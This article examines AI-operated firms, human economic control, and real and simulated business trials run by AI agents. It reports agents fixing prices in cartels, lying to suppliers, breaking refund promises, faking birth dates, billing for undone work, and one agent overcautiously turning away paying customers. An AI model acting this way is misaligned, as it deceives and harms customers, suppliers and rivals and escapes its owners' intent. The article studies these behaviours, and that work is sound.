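# Firms operated end to end by AI agents and the loss of human economic control

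## What an AI-operated firm is and how people control ordinary companies

An AI-operated firm is a business in which AI agents make all or nearly all operating and strategic decisions, even if people own it or do physical work for it. Operating decisions are the daily ones, such as what to stock, what to charge and whom to hire. Strategic decisions are the ones that set the firm's direction, such as which market to enter, how much to borrow and when to close a branch. In an ordinary company, people make both kinds of decision, using market signals such as prices, sales and profits as evidence. In an AI-operated firm, software interprets these signals and acts on them. Few if any businesses fit this definition completely, but several that come close opened in 2025 and 2026. If such firms became common, people might lose the ability to steer the economy, even if it were rich and growing.

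### AI agents

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and takes actions over many steps, such as sending emails, spending money or writing code, with little or no human direction. A system that changes the prices in a web shop, watches the sales for a week and changes the prices again is an agent, but a chatbot that answers a question about pricing is not. In *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025), the economists Hadfield and Koh give an example of the kind of instruction that developers want agents to handle. It is a test from the AI entrepreneur Mustafa Suleyman, in which an agent must turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a catalogue of systems already in use, includes only systems that can pursue complex goals, such as "make money", and can use software tools to change things in the world rather than only converse with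 users.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) ranks agents' autonomy by the user's role, which may be operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or, at the highest level, observer. On this view, autonomy is a design choice partly separate from ability. A developer can make a very capable agent ask before each purchase, or let a mediocre one spend without asking. Most agents fall below the highest level. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of definitions, reports that fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation, but it bases this on work from 2025, and the field has moved quickly since.

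Many firms use AI without being AI-operated. *The Agentic Economy* (2026) notes that a firm can adopt AI tools without delegating economically meaningful decisions to them. If a retailer's staff ask a language model for a sales forecast but decide themselves what to order, the retailer is still an ordinary company.

### No employees, no human decision-makers, no human owner

"Zero-human", "AI-run" and "autonomous" can refer to the absence of three different things, and a firm can lack any one of them without lacking the others. News reports and company announcements often use the terms interchangeably.

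A firm with no employees may still have a person in charge. In *Zero-Human Companies Still Need Humans* (2026), an episode of the podcast DevOps Paradox, co-host Viktor Farcic objected that a founder with a team of AI agents has a one-human company. The founder still picks the product and catches the mistakes.

A firm with no human decision-makers may still employ people. At Andon Market, a small shop in San Francisco, an AI agent named Luna decides on stock and prices and hires and directs the staff, according to *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (Quinn, 2026). The absence of human decision-makers defines an AI-operated firm, and it is also the absence that publicity most often overstates. Skyfall AI, a San Francisco company, advertises an "AI CEO" that runs businesses, but according to its own press release, a human owner still sets the direction. The "zero-person company"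 set up by the accounting firm KPMG and the University of Amsterdam has a human supervisory board, which its AI chief executive consulted when choosing what to sell. HurumoAI, described in *A journalist created a startup run almost entirely by AI agents* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026), had a human chief executive alongside an AI one. People had a role in strategy in all three cases, so none is an AI-operated firm in the full sense.

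Of the ways a firm can lack humans, having no human owner is the rarest and legally the strangest. Companies can own other companies, but the chain normally ends in at least one beneficial owner, the natural person (a human rather than a company) who ultimately owns or controls the business. Some exceptions are old, such as the charitable foundation, which has no owners but is run by human trustees, who can own a large business through it. A human owner is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for human control.

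Forecasts tend to merge the categories too. The consultancy BCG imagines an "AI-only firm" with no human employees and an AI chief executive. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The wisdom of Dwarkesh* (2025), imagines a company where "all the workers and managers are AIs". Both descriptions remove human workers and managers but leave open who would own the firm. A fictional history, *Looking back from 2041*, keeps the categories separate. Companies without human workers appear in 2032 as gimmicks with human boards. Over the next few years, many companies lose nearly all their human managers but keep human directors and some human staff. Firms with no human control "even in theory" are still a tiny fraction in 2041. The story is an illustration, not a forecast, but its order of events is plausible because a company need not automate its workers before its managers.

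### How an ordinary company works

Hadfield and Koh call firms "fictional entities created by corporate law". The law treats a company as a legal person, so it can own property, make contracts, and bring or face lawsuits in its own name. Shareholders supply money in exchange for shares and elect directors. The directors meet as a board, set the broad course and appoint the officers, such as the chief executive and the head of finance. The officers run the business and hire everyone else. In a small company, one person may be the only shareholder, director and officer. Many American businesses are instead limited liability companies, or LLCs, a more flexible form whose owners, called members, can set most rules of control by agreement.

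Limited liability means that a company's owners can usually lose only what they put in. If a company fails with debts of $300,000 and assets of $120,000, its creditors lose $180,000, and the shareholders do not have to cover the loss with their own money. A lawyer told the news site Spotlight Delaware that people form such companies so that owners are "not automatically liable for the debts and obligations of the entity". The protection encourages people to invest in businesses they do not run, but it also moves part of the risk onto everyone who deals with the firm.

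In exchange for their money, the owners get a claim on whatever remains after the company has paid everyone else. Suppose a bakery takes in $1 million a year and pays $500,000 in wages, $350,000 to suppliers and its landlord, and $50,000 in interest and taxes. The owners' share is the remaining $100,000. If sales fall by 15 percent and the bills stay the same, the bakery loses $50,000 and the owners' stake loses value. Staff, suppliers and lenders have mostly fixed claims, so the owners gain or lose most from each good or bad decision, which is the usual economic argument for giving them the votes.

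### Principals and agents

Owners who do not run the business themselves face what economists call the principal-agent problem. A principal delegates a task to an agent, but the two may have different goals and different information. For example, a restaurant owner might live in another city and pay her manager a percentage of monthly sales. The manager offers constant discounts, which raise sales and his pay, but the restaurant loses money on every meal. The owner sees only the sales figure until the annual accounts arrive.

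This relationship recurs at each level of a company, from shareholders to directors to officers to staff. Much of company law and practice exists to limit the problems it creates, through audits, bonuses paid in shares, legal duties of loyalty and the threat of dismissal. None of these works perfectly, since no contract can anticipate every situation.

An AI agent is also an agent in this economic sense, because it acts for someone else. Hadfield and Koh compare the designer of an AI system to a principal who must write an incomplete contract. Developers train AI systems to score well on a measure of success that never captures everything the developers care about, and the training leaves the systems' actual goals hard to inspect. As a result, Hadfield and Koh write, "we cannot be sure what they are optimizing". They cite an experiment in which researchers trained a language model to write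 insecure code. When a user described troubles with a spouse, the model suggested hiring an assassin, which nobody had trained it to do.

Software is not obviously a worse delegate than a person. Hadfield and Koh note that designers can in principle build agents with no inclination to shirk, which is a large part of what owners now pay to prevent. But several of the usual remedies don't work on an AI agent, because it has no salary or career to lose and cannot go to prison. The owner has to rely on design, testing, records of what the agent did, and the ability to switch it off.

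### Six channels of control

Shareholders are only one of the groups that steer what firms do. In a market economy people exert influence through at least six channels.

1. Owning. Owners can vote out directors, sell their shares or close the business. People would lose this channel if firms came to have no natural person behind them, or if owners kept their shares but could no longer replace the software in charge.

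2. Managing. Directors, officers and managers choose products, prices and suppliers, and they can turn down a profitable plan because they think it wrong. People would lose this channel if firms handed those decisions to AI agents and nobody kept a practical ability to review and reverse them.

3. Working. Firms need staff, so staff can bargain, strike, resign, refuse an illegal order or report it to the authorities. People would lose this channel if AI agents and robots did the work well and cheaply enough that firms could do without them.

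4. Buying. Customers' spending determines which products survive, and a boycott can change a firm's conduct. People would lose this channel if AI-operated firms sold mainly to one another, or if software did people's shopping in ways that departed from what they wanted.

5. Lending. Banks and bondholders decide which firms can expand, and they attach conditions to their money. People would lose this channel if AI-operated firms grew out of their own profits or borrowed from lenders that were themselves AI-operated.

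6. Making and enforcing law. Voters, legislators, regulators and courts set the terms on which every firm operates, through taxes, fines, licences, disclosure rules and the power to dissolve a company. People would lose this channel if officials could no longer find out who answered for a firm, keep up with its decisions or make a penalty stick.

Few people use all six channels. Most adults work and buy things, but far fewer sit on a board or decide on loans. The channels also overlap, so a weak one matters less while the others remain effective. Residents of a town who own no shares in the local factory can still regulate it, and they can choose whether to work there.

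The other controls on the list depend on law. Hadfield and Koh point out that voluntary trade depends on rules of property, contract and agency, and that a firm must register with a state before it can use that state's courts. They add that no comparable system of identity and registration yet exists for AI agents. A legislature that creates companies can also change the conditions on which they exist, but courts and regulators need an identifiable party to act against.

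The threat to people's control through work is perhaps the easiest to picture. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) describes a possible global economy in which AI agents trade with one another and create value "independently of human labor". Control through buying can fail less visibly. Hadfield and Koh consider a market in which AI agents shop for people and sometimes choose wrongly. Prices still reflect what people want if each shopper has little effect on the price and the mistakes are independent and average out to zero. But if millions of people use agents with the same bias, such as a preference for one marketplace, the errors add up and prices stop being a good guide to what people want. This seems a real possibility, since many shopping agents could be copies of a few underlying models.

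### Income and control

Receiving income from an economy means having a claim on part of what it produces, while controlling it means being able to change what it produces, how and for whom. Income and control often go together, but many people have one without the other. A retiree whose pension fund owns shares in a thousand companies draws income from all of them but directs none. A competition regulator can block a merger worth billions without having any share in the profits.

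A bill in the US state of Delaware would separate ownership of a company from its management. The Delaware House of Representatives' *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026) would create an "artificial intelligence company" with a single owner, called the member, and an AI agent as its manager. The member would have a share in profits and losses and a right to distributions, while the agent would manage the business. The member would keep some control by choosing the agent, and anyone applying to join the state's planned trial of such companies must swear that they can terminate the agent. Applicants must themselves be legal entities, so during the trial any natural person who profits would do so through at least one other company.

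Generous incomes would therefore not settle the worry about losing control of the economy. Everyone might live on dividends or government payments from AI-operated firms and have no practical way to redirect those firms. Some people would accept that, and Farcic, the podcast host, joked that his ideal job is to be the one person who cashes the checks. But income without control lasts only as long as whoever or whatever has control keeps paying. Hadfield and Koh summarize a theoretical model by the economists Jeffrey Ely and Balázs Szentes in which even the income disappears. Machines in the model can produce either goods for people or more machines, and some "mutant" machines copy themselves faster than they wear out. When the market cannot fully distinguish mutants from well-behaved machines, the mutants take over in every stable outcome, all activity consists of AI producing AI, and human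 consumption falls to zero. The result depends heavily on the assumption that mutants can go undetected, and it is more a warning about what prices can fail to reflect than a prediction.

### Why the question became practical

Until recently all this was theoretical. In January 2025 OpenAI released Operator, an agent that types and clicks in a web browser, and in May it released Codex, which carries out multi-step software tasks. Around mid-2025 the start-up Andon Labs put an AI-run vending machine in the offices of the AI company Anthropic, and AI-run shops and cafes followed within a year, as Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*. By November 2026 Skyfall AI had bought three businesses for its software to run, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Skyfall AI launches Steve-001 to run 3 businesses it acquired*.

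Lawmakers took up the question at almost the same time. Delaware matters because more than two-thirds of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, have their legal home there. Government Technology reported that Delaware's secretary of state, Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, told the state's AI commission that an AI agent probably could not start an LLC under existing rules because of the "human touches" in them. She later argued in an article with the head of Norm Ai, the company leading the project with the state, that the prospect of software running a company was "no longer hypothetical" (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026), in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*). Both have a stake in the plan, but Congress has taken it seriously too. On October 26, 2026, the chairman of the House Oversight Committee, James Comer, asked Delaware's governor for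 documents about it, according to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026). Quinn reported that the bill was still a draft in mid-November and that nobody had introduced it.

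## How AI agents run real businesses, and how well they have done

In the best-documented trials so far, AI agents have run shops, a café and websites with real money for between a day and several months. Most of these businesses lost money, and people did more of the work than one would expect from the publicity. The agents are already competent at sourcing goods, writing code and answering customers, but they are worse at finding buyers, remembering their own decisions and refusing bad deals.

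### One turn of the operating cycle

Andon Labs, the start-up behind most of these trials, divides each of its shops among several agents. According to Fortune (2026), a lead agent acts as chief executive, and sub-agents handle purchasing, customer messages and logistics. Suppose a firm of this kind sells holiday cards online. One turn of its operating cycle might go like this:

1. The lead agent reads the bank balance, last week's sales and its own notes. It sets a goal, such as 40 orders by Friday at a profit of at least $5 each.
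2. It splits the goal into tasks. One sub-agent orders card stock by email and pays with the firm's debit card. Another writes the code for a new page of the web shop, a third buys search advertising, and a fourth answers customers.
3. Customers pay through an online payment service, the money reaches the bank account, and the advertising platform reports the number of clicks.
4. The lead agent compares these figures with the goal. If 300 clicks cost $240 and brought in six orders, it may raise the price, rewrite the page or drop the product. It records the decision in its notes, and the cycle starts again.

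Each step depends on tools that an ordinary chatbot lacks. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in its latest trial, Andon gave every business a US bank account, a debit card, the payment service Stripe, web hosting, a browser, email and the ability to start sub-agents. An agent also needs a form of memory, because a language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, and weeks of emails and transactions soon exceed that limit. The agent therefore keeps notes to consult later, but they help only if it checks them.

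The cycle can stall when one agent hands work to another. Stanciuc reports that at one of Skyfall AI's businesses, a growth agent assigned a website update to an engineering agent, and the two kept passing it back and forth because neither took responsibility for it and one lacked the access to make the change. The system eventually rewrote its own rules, and a coordinating agent now settles such disagreements.

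Agents also have trouble dealing with outside companies, because many online services expect a customer who has a date of birth and can accept legal terms. An agent faced with a form that asks for these has to stop, invent an answer or find a person. The last step, changing the plan, is the hardest to judge from outside, because an agent can describe its own mistake accurately and then repeat it.

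### Project Vend

Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes the first widely reported trial, in which Claude Sonnet 3.7, one of the company's AI models, ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month in spring 2025. The shop consisted of a refrigerator, some baskets and a tablet for self-checkout. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and talked to customers on the messaging service Slack. Anthropic told it to make a profit and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero.

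Claudius lost money, mostly through errors any shopkeeper would recognise. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that sells for $15 online, Claudius only promised to keep the request in mind. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, and for a time it told customers to send money to an account it had made up. It also gave discount codes to people who pressed for them. After an employee pointed out that a 25 percent staff discount made little sense when nearly all the customers were staff, Claudius agreed and announced that it would end the codes, but it was offering them again within days.

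Andon's agents did no better elsewhere that summer. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) states that none had made a meaningful profit, even though Andon's team regularly intervened. One agent sold credits for future purchases at its happy-hour price, in effect borrowing from customers on terrible terms.

The second phase went better. Anthropic's follow-up report, *Project Vend* (2025), describes how Claudius received newer models, a customer database, a proper web browser and an inventory system that always displayed what each item had cost. Weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared, and the business expanded to New York and London. One of the most useful changes was simply telling Claudius to check prices and delivery times with its research tools before quoting them. It then quoted higher prices and longer delivery times, but they were more realistic.

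Anthropic also appointed a second agent, Seymour Cash, as chief executive over Claudius, to set targets and stop the giveaways. Discounts fell by about 80 percent, but Cash tripled refunds and approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. Anthropic suspects that the shop became profitable despite Cash, which ran on the same model as Claudius and shared many of its blind spots. Agents that run on the same model may therefore be weak checks on each other, even when they hold different posts in a firm. A third agent, which had the separate job of designing and ordering custom merchandise, was more successful.

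Both managers remained naive about the law. They were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions for the following January until an employee mentioned that Congress had banned such contracts in 1958. Claudius also tried to hire a security guard at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. Anthropic attributes much of this to the models being trained to be helpful, which led them to make business decisions like "a friend who just wants to be nice".

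### A shop in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm

Andon next gave its agents premises and staff. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that the company signed a three-year lease in San Francisco and gave an agent named Luna $100,000, a corporate card and internet access. It told Luna to open a store and make a profit. Luna, which runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6, designed the brand, chose to stock books, candles and games, set the prices and opening hours, and commissioned a mural. It supervises the shop through security cameras, email and a phone line. According to an Andon statement quoted by the trade news site Blooloop, Luna also posted job listings, interviewed applicants by phone and chose whom to hire.

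Andon Market opened on April 1, 2026. Thirteen days later, the AI agent Luna wrote a page titled *On Running a Real Business*, which reported growing revenue, deals to sell local artists' work and a new book club, but also suppliers who had stopped replying and tools that did not work. The newsletter LobsterBlog, citing a report in TIME, puts the shop's balance at $61,186 after five months, down about $39,000. The Hustle's *What happens when your AI boss is kinda dumb?* says the shop was "down $62k" after four months, but it appears to have confused the money left with the money lost.

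The Hustle reports that the rent is $7,500 a month, or $37,500 over five months, which is nearly as much as the balance fell. If Luna pays the rent from that account, sales have roughly covered the other bills Luna pays from it. Those bills may not include wages, because Andon is the legal employer. Some of the spending was wasted, such as the money spent on misprinted mugs and $700 worth of prints of Luna's own art.

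In August 2026 Andon announced that Luna had decided to dismiss a worker, which the company believed no AI boss had done before. The worker had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier and then lost track of it, so it issued warnings and arranged training but took no contractual action. According to Stan, Andon's staff eventually asked Luna to search its memory for its own rules and assess whether the worker was still a good fit. Luna recommended dismissing the worker, and people at Andon reviewed and carried out the recommendation.

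In LobsterBlog's version, Luna first proposed a formal warning and recommended dismissal only after a manager at Andon made clear that this was the desired outcome. If so, the decision was as much Andon's as Luna's. The company conceded that Luna had needed "a nudge". Lukas Petersson, one of Andon's founders, said that a human boss would probably have acted much sooner. A remaining employee described Luna as "a damn near non-entity" in Pirate Wires' *The First Human Fired by AI* (2026). He called the job the easiest he had ever had and worried more about the shop's failure to make money than about the dismissal.

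Andon's Stockholm café, run by an agent named Mona, has similar trouble with stock. In its first week of ordering, Mona bought 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove, according to Andon's account, quoted in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026). When the baristas objected, Mona suggested using the high-speed oven, until they pointed out that the eggs would probably explode. Mona also ordered 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. The baristas set up a "Hall of Shame" on a shelf visible to customers.

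The café's sales are small. An undated summary by the news tracker Distill Intelligence puts the total at 44,000 Swedish kronor, a few thousand dollars. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports that by November 2026 the café was still making fewer than ten sales on most days. On many of those days, Mona's running costs matched or exceeded the takings. AI companies charge for their models by the token, a short piece of text, and an agent that reads and writes all day uses many tokens.

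### Steve-001 and the advantage of existing customers

Skyfall AI began with businesses that already had customers. In July 2026 it said it would spend up to $1 million on a small software or online retail business and try to double its revenue within six months. By November its network of agents, Steve-001, was running three small digital businesses. Stanciuc reports that monthly revenue at one had risen 127.7 percent since Skyfall bought it, while revenue at another was still 3 percent below its level at purchase. The third was too new to assess.

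These are Skyfall's own figures, and they describe revenue rather than profit. A business can double its revenue by spending more on advertising than the new customers bring in. It is also unclear how the businesses would have done under their previous owners. Still, the first business's result is the most promising commercial result in any of these trials, and it came under a human owner who approves the most important decisions. Buying an operating business also means the agents don't have to persuade the first strangers to pay, which is very hard for them.

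### Fifteen businesses in 77 hours

Andon tested that task directly in a trial called Make Me a Million-Bench, or MMM-Bench, published on December 5, 2026. Three leading models took part: OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Google's Gemini 4 Neon. Each had to start five businesses, with $1,000 per business, on Pion, Andon's platform for autonomous companies. The agents came up with the ideas, built the websites, bought advertising and served real customers. The businesses opened on November 30 and ran for 77 hours.

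According to Faisal, the rules barred the agents from contacting strangers to find customers and required them to make refunds easy, deliver within 24 hours, and sell something that a customer could not get simply by asking a chatbot. All 15 businesses lost money. Together they made 12 sales worth $825.91 and lost $2,742. The ranges below come from the results for each business in Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*.

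| Model | Sales | Revenue | Average loss per business | Smallest and largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $89 | $18 and $254 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $203 | $95 and $503 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $256 | $130 and $311 |

Fable made nearly all the sales. Its Rescheck Desk sold builders four reports on energy-code compliance for a total of $316, and Same Day Funeral Programs took in $338 from two orders. Two other businesses, one with a Santa theme and one offering translations, made five sales worth about $44 in all. Finding these customers was expensive. The funeral business lost $503 despite its $338 in revenue, so it must have spent about $840 to win two orders. Rescheck Desk came closer to breaking even, spending about $450 to bring in $316.

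All 12 sales came through Google's search advertising. Faisal reports that 1.7 percent of the clicks on Fable's advertisements led to a purchase, against about 4 percent for a typical business run by people. By a rough calculation, the same clicks would have produced about 26 sales at the human rate instead of 11, and about $1,640 in revenue at the same average price. Fable's five businesses spent about $1,710 altogether, so they would have nearly broken even if the extra orders had cost nothing to fulfil.

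Andon ranked the models by average profit, so Astra came first without selling anything. A business that did nothing would have kept its $1,000 and beaten all 15 models. Astra came fairly close to doing nothing, spending an average of only $65 per business on advertising. It asked for human help 21 times and would not agree to websites' terms of service for its businesses. It also took the 24-hour delivery rule so literally that it turned paying customers away.

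Andon said Astra won by "calculating that doing nothing was the most profitable strategy". *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, reports that Andon attributed this conclusion more to pessimism than to data. The pessimism was correct for this contest, since Fable got back only about 41 cents for each dollar it spent. But Astra could hardly have known that, because it ran so few advertisements. Over a year, a firm that never tests its market can't find out which product would have worked. An owner hoping for a lasting business would probably prefer Fable's record despite its larger loss, because Fable had paying customers.

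Neon was the most independent of the three and completed tasks that the other models passed to a person. It also twice entered made-up birth dates on sign-up forms and promised customers things it did not yet have. Fable refused to enter a false date. In this small sample, the model that needed people least was also the one that cut corners, so counting requests for help would be a bad way to measure how ready an agent is to work alone.

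Fable made sales in four of its five businesses, while the other two models made one sale between them, which is fairly good evidence that Fable was better at selling. The order of second and third place is much less meaningful, because the funeral business alone accounts for half of Fable's losses. Fable's other four businesses lost an average of about $128. The test lasted only 77 hours, too short for repeat custom or word of mouth, and it ran in early December, when the holiday season makes trading unusual.

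Andon concluded that leading models cannot yet run a profitable business on their own but are getting close. The company operates a platform for such businesses, so it has an interest in the claim that they are close, although the advertising figures give that claim some support. The accounts also leave out the cost of running the models, which could be large. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes a trial in which seven models each received $300, a computer and 72 hours to make as much money as possible. They earned nothing, and one billed strangers for work it had not done. Almost all of them put themselves to sleep for most of the time, one for more than 40 hours straight. Even so, running the models cost about $2,800, nearly eight times the $360 they spent on transactions.

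### Why simulated profits have not carried over

The same kinds of model do much better in simulations. Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* puts an agent in charge of a simulated vending machine for a year and scores it on the money in its bank account at the end, averaged over five runs. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, the agent manages stock, orders, prices and daily fees, and negotiates with suppliers, some of whom try to cheat it. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra led with an average of $15,515, followed by Claude Opus 5 with $11,182 and Claude Opus 4.7 with $10,937. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged $9,619. The models in MMM-Bench are newer than any of these.

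Agents did worse in another simulation, Mini Amusement Parks, which Skyfall built before it bought any businesses. The player runs a theme park. In results Skyfall published in late 2025, humans did several times better than the leading language models. Models have improved a lot since then, so the gap may well be smaller now.

GPT-5.6 Sol allows a direct comparison between simulated and real business. Bottleneck Labs' *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business* describes how the model took over a simple iPhone app with 61 users. It had $350, a computer, an email address and 24 hours to make the business grow. It made several legitimate improvements to the code but spent most of the day looking for a way to reach customers. It finished with 66 users, no new revenue and $250.50 left. Likewise, GPT-6 Astra topped the Vending-Bench ranking in September, but its successor sold nothing in MMM-Bench.

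The most likely reason is that the simulation leaves out the hardest part of the real job, which is finding customers. The simulated agent has to stock, price and haggle, but people already walk past its vending machine, while the app and the 15 new businesses had to find their own customers. The simulated agent also never has to give a date of birth. Real customers are more inventive than simulated ones, and Anthropic's staff spent months talking Claudius into bad deals. Anthropic concluded that simulations "only get you so far", because situations come up in a real shop that the designers of a simulation didn't think to include.

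Time is another difference, since an agent with a simulated year can learn from hundreds of days of sales. But it can't be the whole explanation, because Luna had five months and a shop on a real street and still did not make a profit.

### What people still did

None of the real businesses ran without people, although their jobs varied from one trial to the next.

| Trial | What people did | Source |
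|---|---|---|
| Project Vend, phase one | Andon's staff restocked the shop and secretly acted as its wholesaler | Anthropic |
| Project Vend, phase two | People checked purchases before paying, delivered goods, filled shelves and rescued the agents from disputes with customers | Anthropic |
| Andon Market | Andon signed the lease, legally employed the staff, and reviewed and carried out the dismissal; the staff ran the shop floor | Stan |
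| Stockholm café | Andon's founders provided the lease and the budget; baristas staffed the café and caught ordering mistakes | The Hustle; Willison |
| Steve-001 | Skyfall bought the businesses; a human owner sets the direction and approves the most important decisions | Stanciuc |
| MMM-Bench | Andon supplied the bank accounts, cards and other tools; a person received tasks that some of the agents would not or could not do | Faisal |

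People stocked Claudius's shelves because software could not do it. Andon, by contrast, employs Luna's staff because it does not want anyone's livelihood to depend on an AI's judgement alone. Better robots could take over the stocking without anyone deciding to reduce human control. The employment contracts and the approvals will last only as long as the companies running these businesses think they are worth keeping.

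## What a firm does when profit is its only measure of success

A firm guided only by market signals will notice almost nothing except what changes its sales or costs. In simulated businesses, AI agents told to maximize a bank balance have fixed prices, lied to suppliers and kept refunds they owed. It is still disputed how much of this behavior comes from the instruction and how much from the model, but newer models given much the same task behave very differently from one another.

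### What prices and profits leave out

Prices condense a lot of information. If frost destroys much of Brazil's coffee crop, a café owner in Stockholm doesn't need to know about it. Beans cost more, so the owner buys fewer or charges more per cup, which is roughly the right response to the shortage. Profit is a similar signal, because a shop that keeps making money is usually selling things for more than the materials and labour in them would be worth elsewhere. An AI agent can read these signals as well as a person can, and faster.

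Some of the harm a firm causes doesn't appear in its accounts. Suppose a laundry saves $200 a week by pouring solvent down a drain, and a family nearby then spends $300 a week on clean water. The laundry's profit rises by $200 a week, but the laundry and the family together are $100 a week worse off. Economists call this kind of harm to outsiders an externality.

Money from deceived customers counts toward profit like any other revenue. A seller who passes off a useless supplement as a cure earns as much as if it worked, at least until buyers find out, and some never do. Profit also barely reflects the needs of people without money. If a pharmacy has one dose of a drug left, it earns more by selling it to someone who will pay $500 for convenience than to someone who needs it badly and has $20.

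Ordinary firms have the same blind spots. Taxes, fines and consumer law correct some of them, and managers correct others because they know the customer, fear a scandal or think the profitable choice is wrong. An AI-operated firm keeps the legal corrections if someone can enforce them, but it keeps the managers' corrections only if its developers or owners build them into the software.

### A bank balance as an incomplete contract

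An owner who tells an agent to maximize a bank balance leaves out most of what she wants. She would probably rather lose $50 than cheat a regular customer, and she does not want the firm to break the law even if it would not be caught. She doesn't mention any of this because a human manager would already know it. Hadfield and Koh compare AI design with incomplete contracts, and this instruction is the simplest case, a contract with one term that leaves the agent to guess the rest.

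A human manager's contract is incomplete too, but a manager, unlike an AI agent, has a career and liberty to lose. In the United States, a person convicted of price-fixing can go to prison for up to ten years. Still, these incentives often fail to prevent misconduct. Staff at the American bank Wells Fargo opened millions of accounts that customers had not requested, because their managers pressed them to meet sales targets.

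Suppose an agent owes a customer a $20 refund. If it refuses to pay, there is a 5 percent chance that the customer's complaint will cost the firm $100, and otherwise nothing happens. Refusing therefore costs an average of 0.05 × $100 = $5, while paying costs $20. An agent that considers only profit refuses, saving the firm $15 on average. Across 1,000 such customers, it would withhold $20,000 in refunds and pay about $5,000 in penalties.

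In general, refusing is profitable whenever the chance of a penalty multiplied by its size is less than the refund. Several changes would reverse the choice:

| Change | Average cost of refusing | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5% × $100 = $5 | Refuse |
| The penalty rises to $500 | 5% × $500 = $25 | Pay |
| The chance of a penalty rises to 25% | 25% × $100 = $25 | Pay |
| A refused customer would have brought $18 in later profit | $5 + $18 = $23 | Pay |
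| The owner deducts unpaid refunds from the agent's score | $5 + $20 = $25 | Pay |

If the chance of a penalty is 5 percent, the firm breaks even on withholding a $20 refund when the penalty is $400, or 20 times the refund. A court order to pay only the $20 owed has almost no effect, which is one reason damages alone can be a weak incentive. The risk of losing future business protects regular customers but not tourists, and it protects nobody in the last week of a test with a fixed end date.

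The owner could also impose a rule, such as "pay every valid refund claim", that applies whatever the cost and however likely the firm is to be caught breaking it. But someone still has to decide which claims are valid, and an agent that otherwise maximizes profit has a reason to find fault with them. The rule works best if the agent accepts its purpose or someone else handles disputed claims.

### Cartels and broken promises in simulated businesses

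Vending-Bench 2, a simulation in which AI agents run a vending machine for a year, comes close to making profit their only measure of success. In Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run machines at the same location and can email and trade with one another, but each has its own score. The instruction reads, "Do whatever it takes to maximize your bank account balance after one year of ..."

Claude World's *Opus 4.6 on Vending-Bench* (2026), an unofficial summary of Andon Labs' findings, describes this as the only instruction, but the prompt Andon Labs published also gives the agent a name, an employer and practical details such as the machine's address. It also includes a warning that the agent will be "judged solely on" its bank account balance.

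In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 set a record on the benchmark, partly by unethical means. According to Claude World, it persuaded all three rivals in the Arena to charge $2.50 for standard items and $3 for water. It falsely told a supplier that it bought more than 500 units a month exclusively from them, and got a 40 percent price cut. When a rival ran out of stock, Opus sold it goods at markups of 22 to 75 percent, which is harsh but ordinary business. Opus also steered rivals towards expensive suppliers while keeping its own good ones secret.

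One customer complained about an expired chocolate bar. According to Claude World, the agent promised her a $3.50 refund but never sent it, reasoning that "every dollar counts". According to a video by Papirus, *Claude Opus 4.6 is Smarter — and Harder to Monitor*, the agent eventually paid because more emails would have cost more than the refund. Claude World's account fits better with Andon's own list of the model's misconduct, quoted by Inc., which includes lying to customers about refunds. In both accounts, the agent treated the debt as a cost to minimize, as in the $20 example.

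Andon Labs has repeated the tests as new models have come out. *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) and *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describe two of the next models. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) covers Opus 5, and Andon's *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) covers three models from September.

| Model and month in 2026 | Price-fixing | Treatment of suppliers and customers | Source |
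|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, February | Organized a cartel of all four agents | Lied to suppliers and avoided refunds | Claude World |
| Claude Opus 4.8, May | In 4 of 12 runs of a separate simulation | No deception found | Andon Labs |
| Claude Fable 5, June | In 9 of 12 runs of the same simulation | Lied to a supplier about a rival quote | Andon Labs |
| Claude Opus 5, July | Proposed or joined cartels in all six Arena games | Invented rival quotes; paid $8.54 in refunds over six games | Andon Labs; TechRepublic |
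| Claude Opus 5.5, September | None; rejected the idea about 30 times | Lied to suppliers and refused refunds | Andon Labs |
| GPT-6 Sol, September | None | Lied to suppliers and kept goods it had not paid for | Andon Labs |
| Grok 4.7, September | None | Lied to suppliers, hid duplicate shipments and refused most refunds | Andon Labs |

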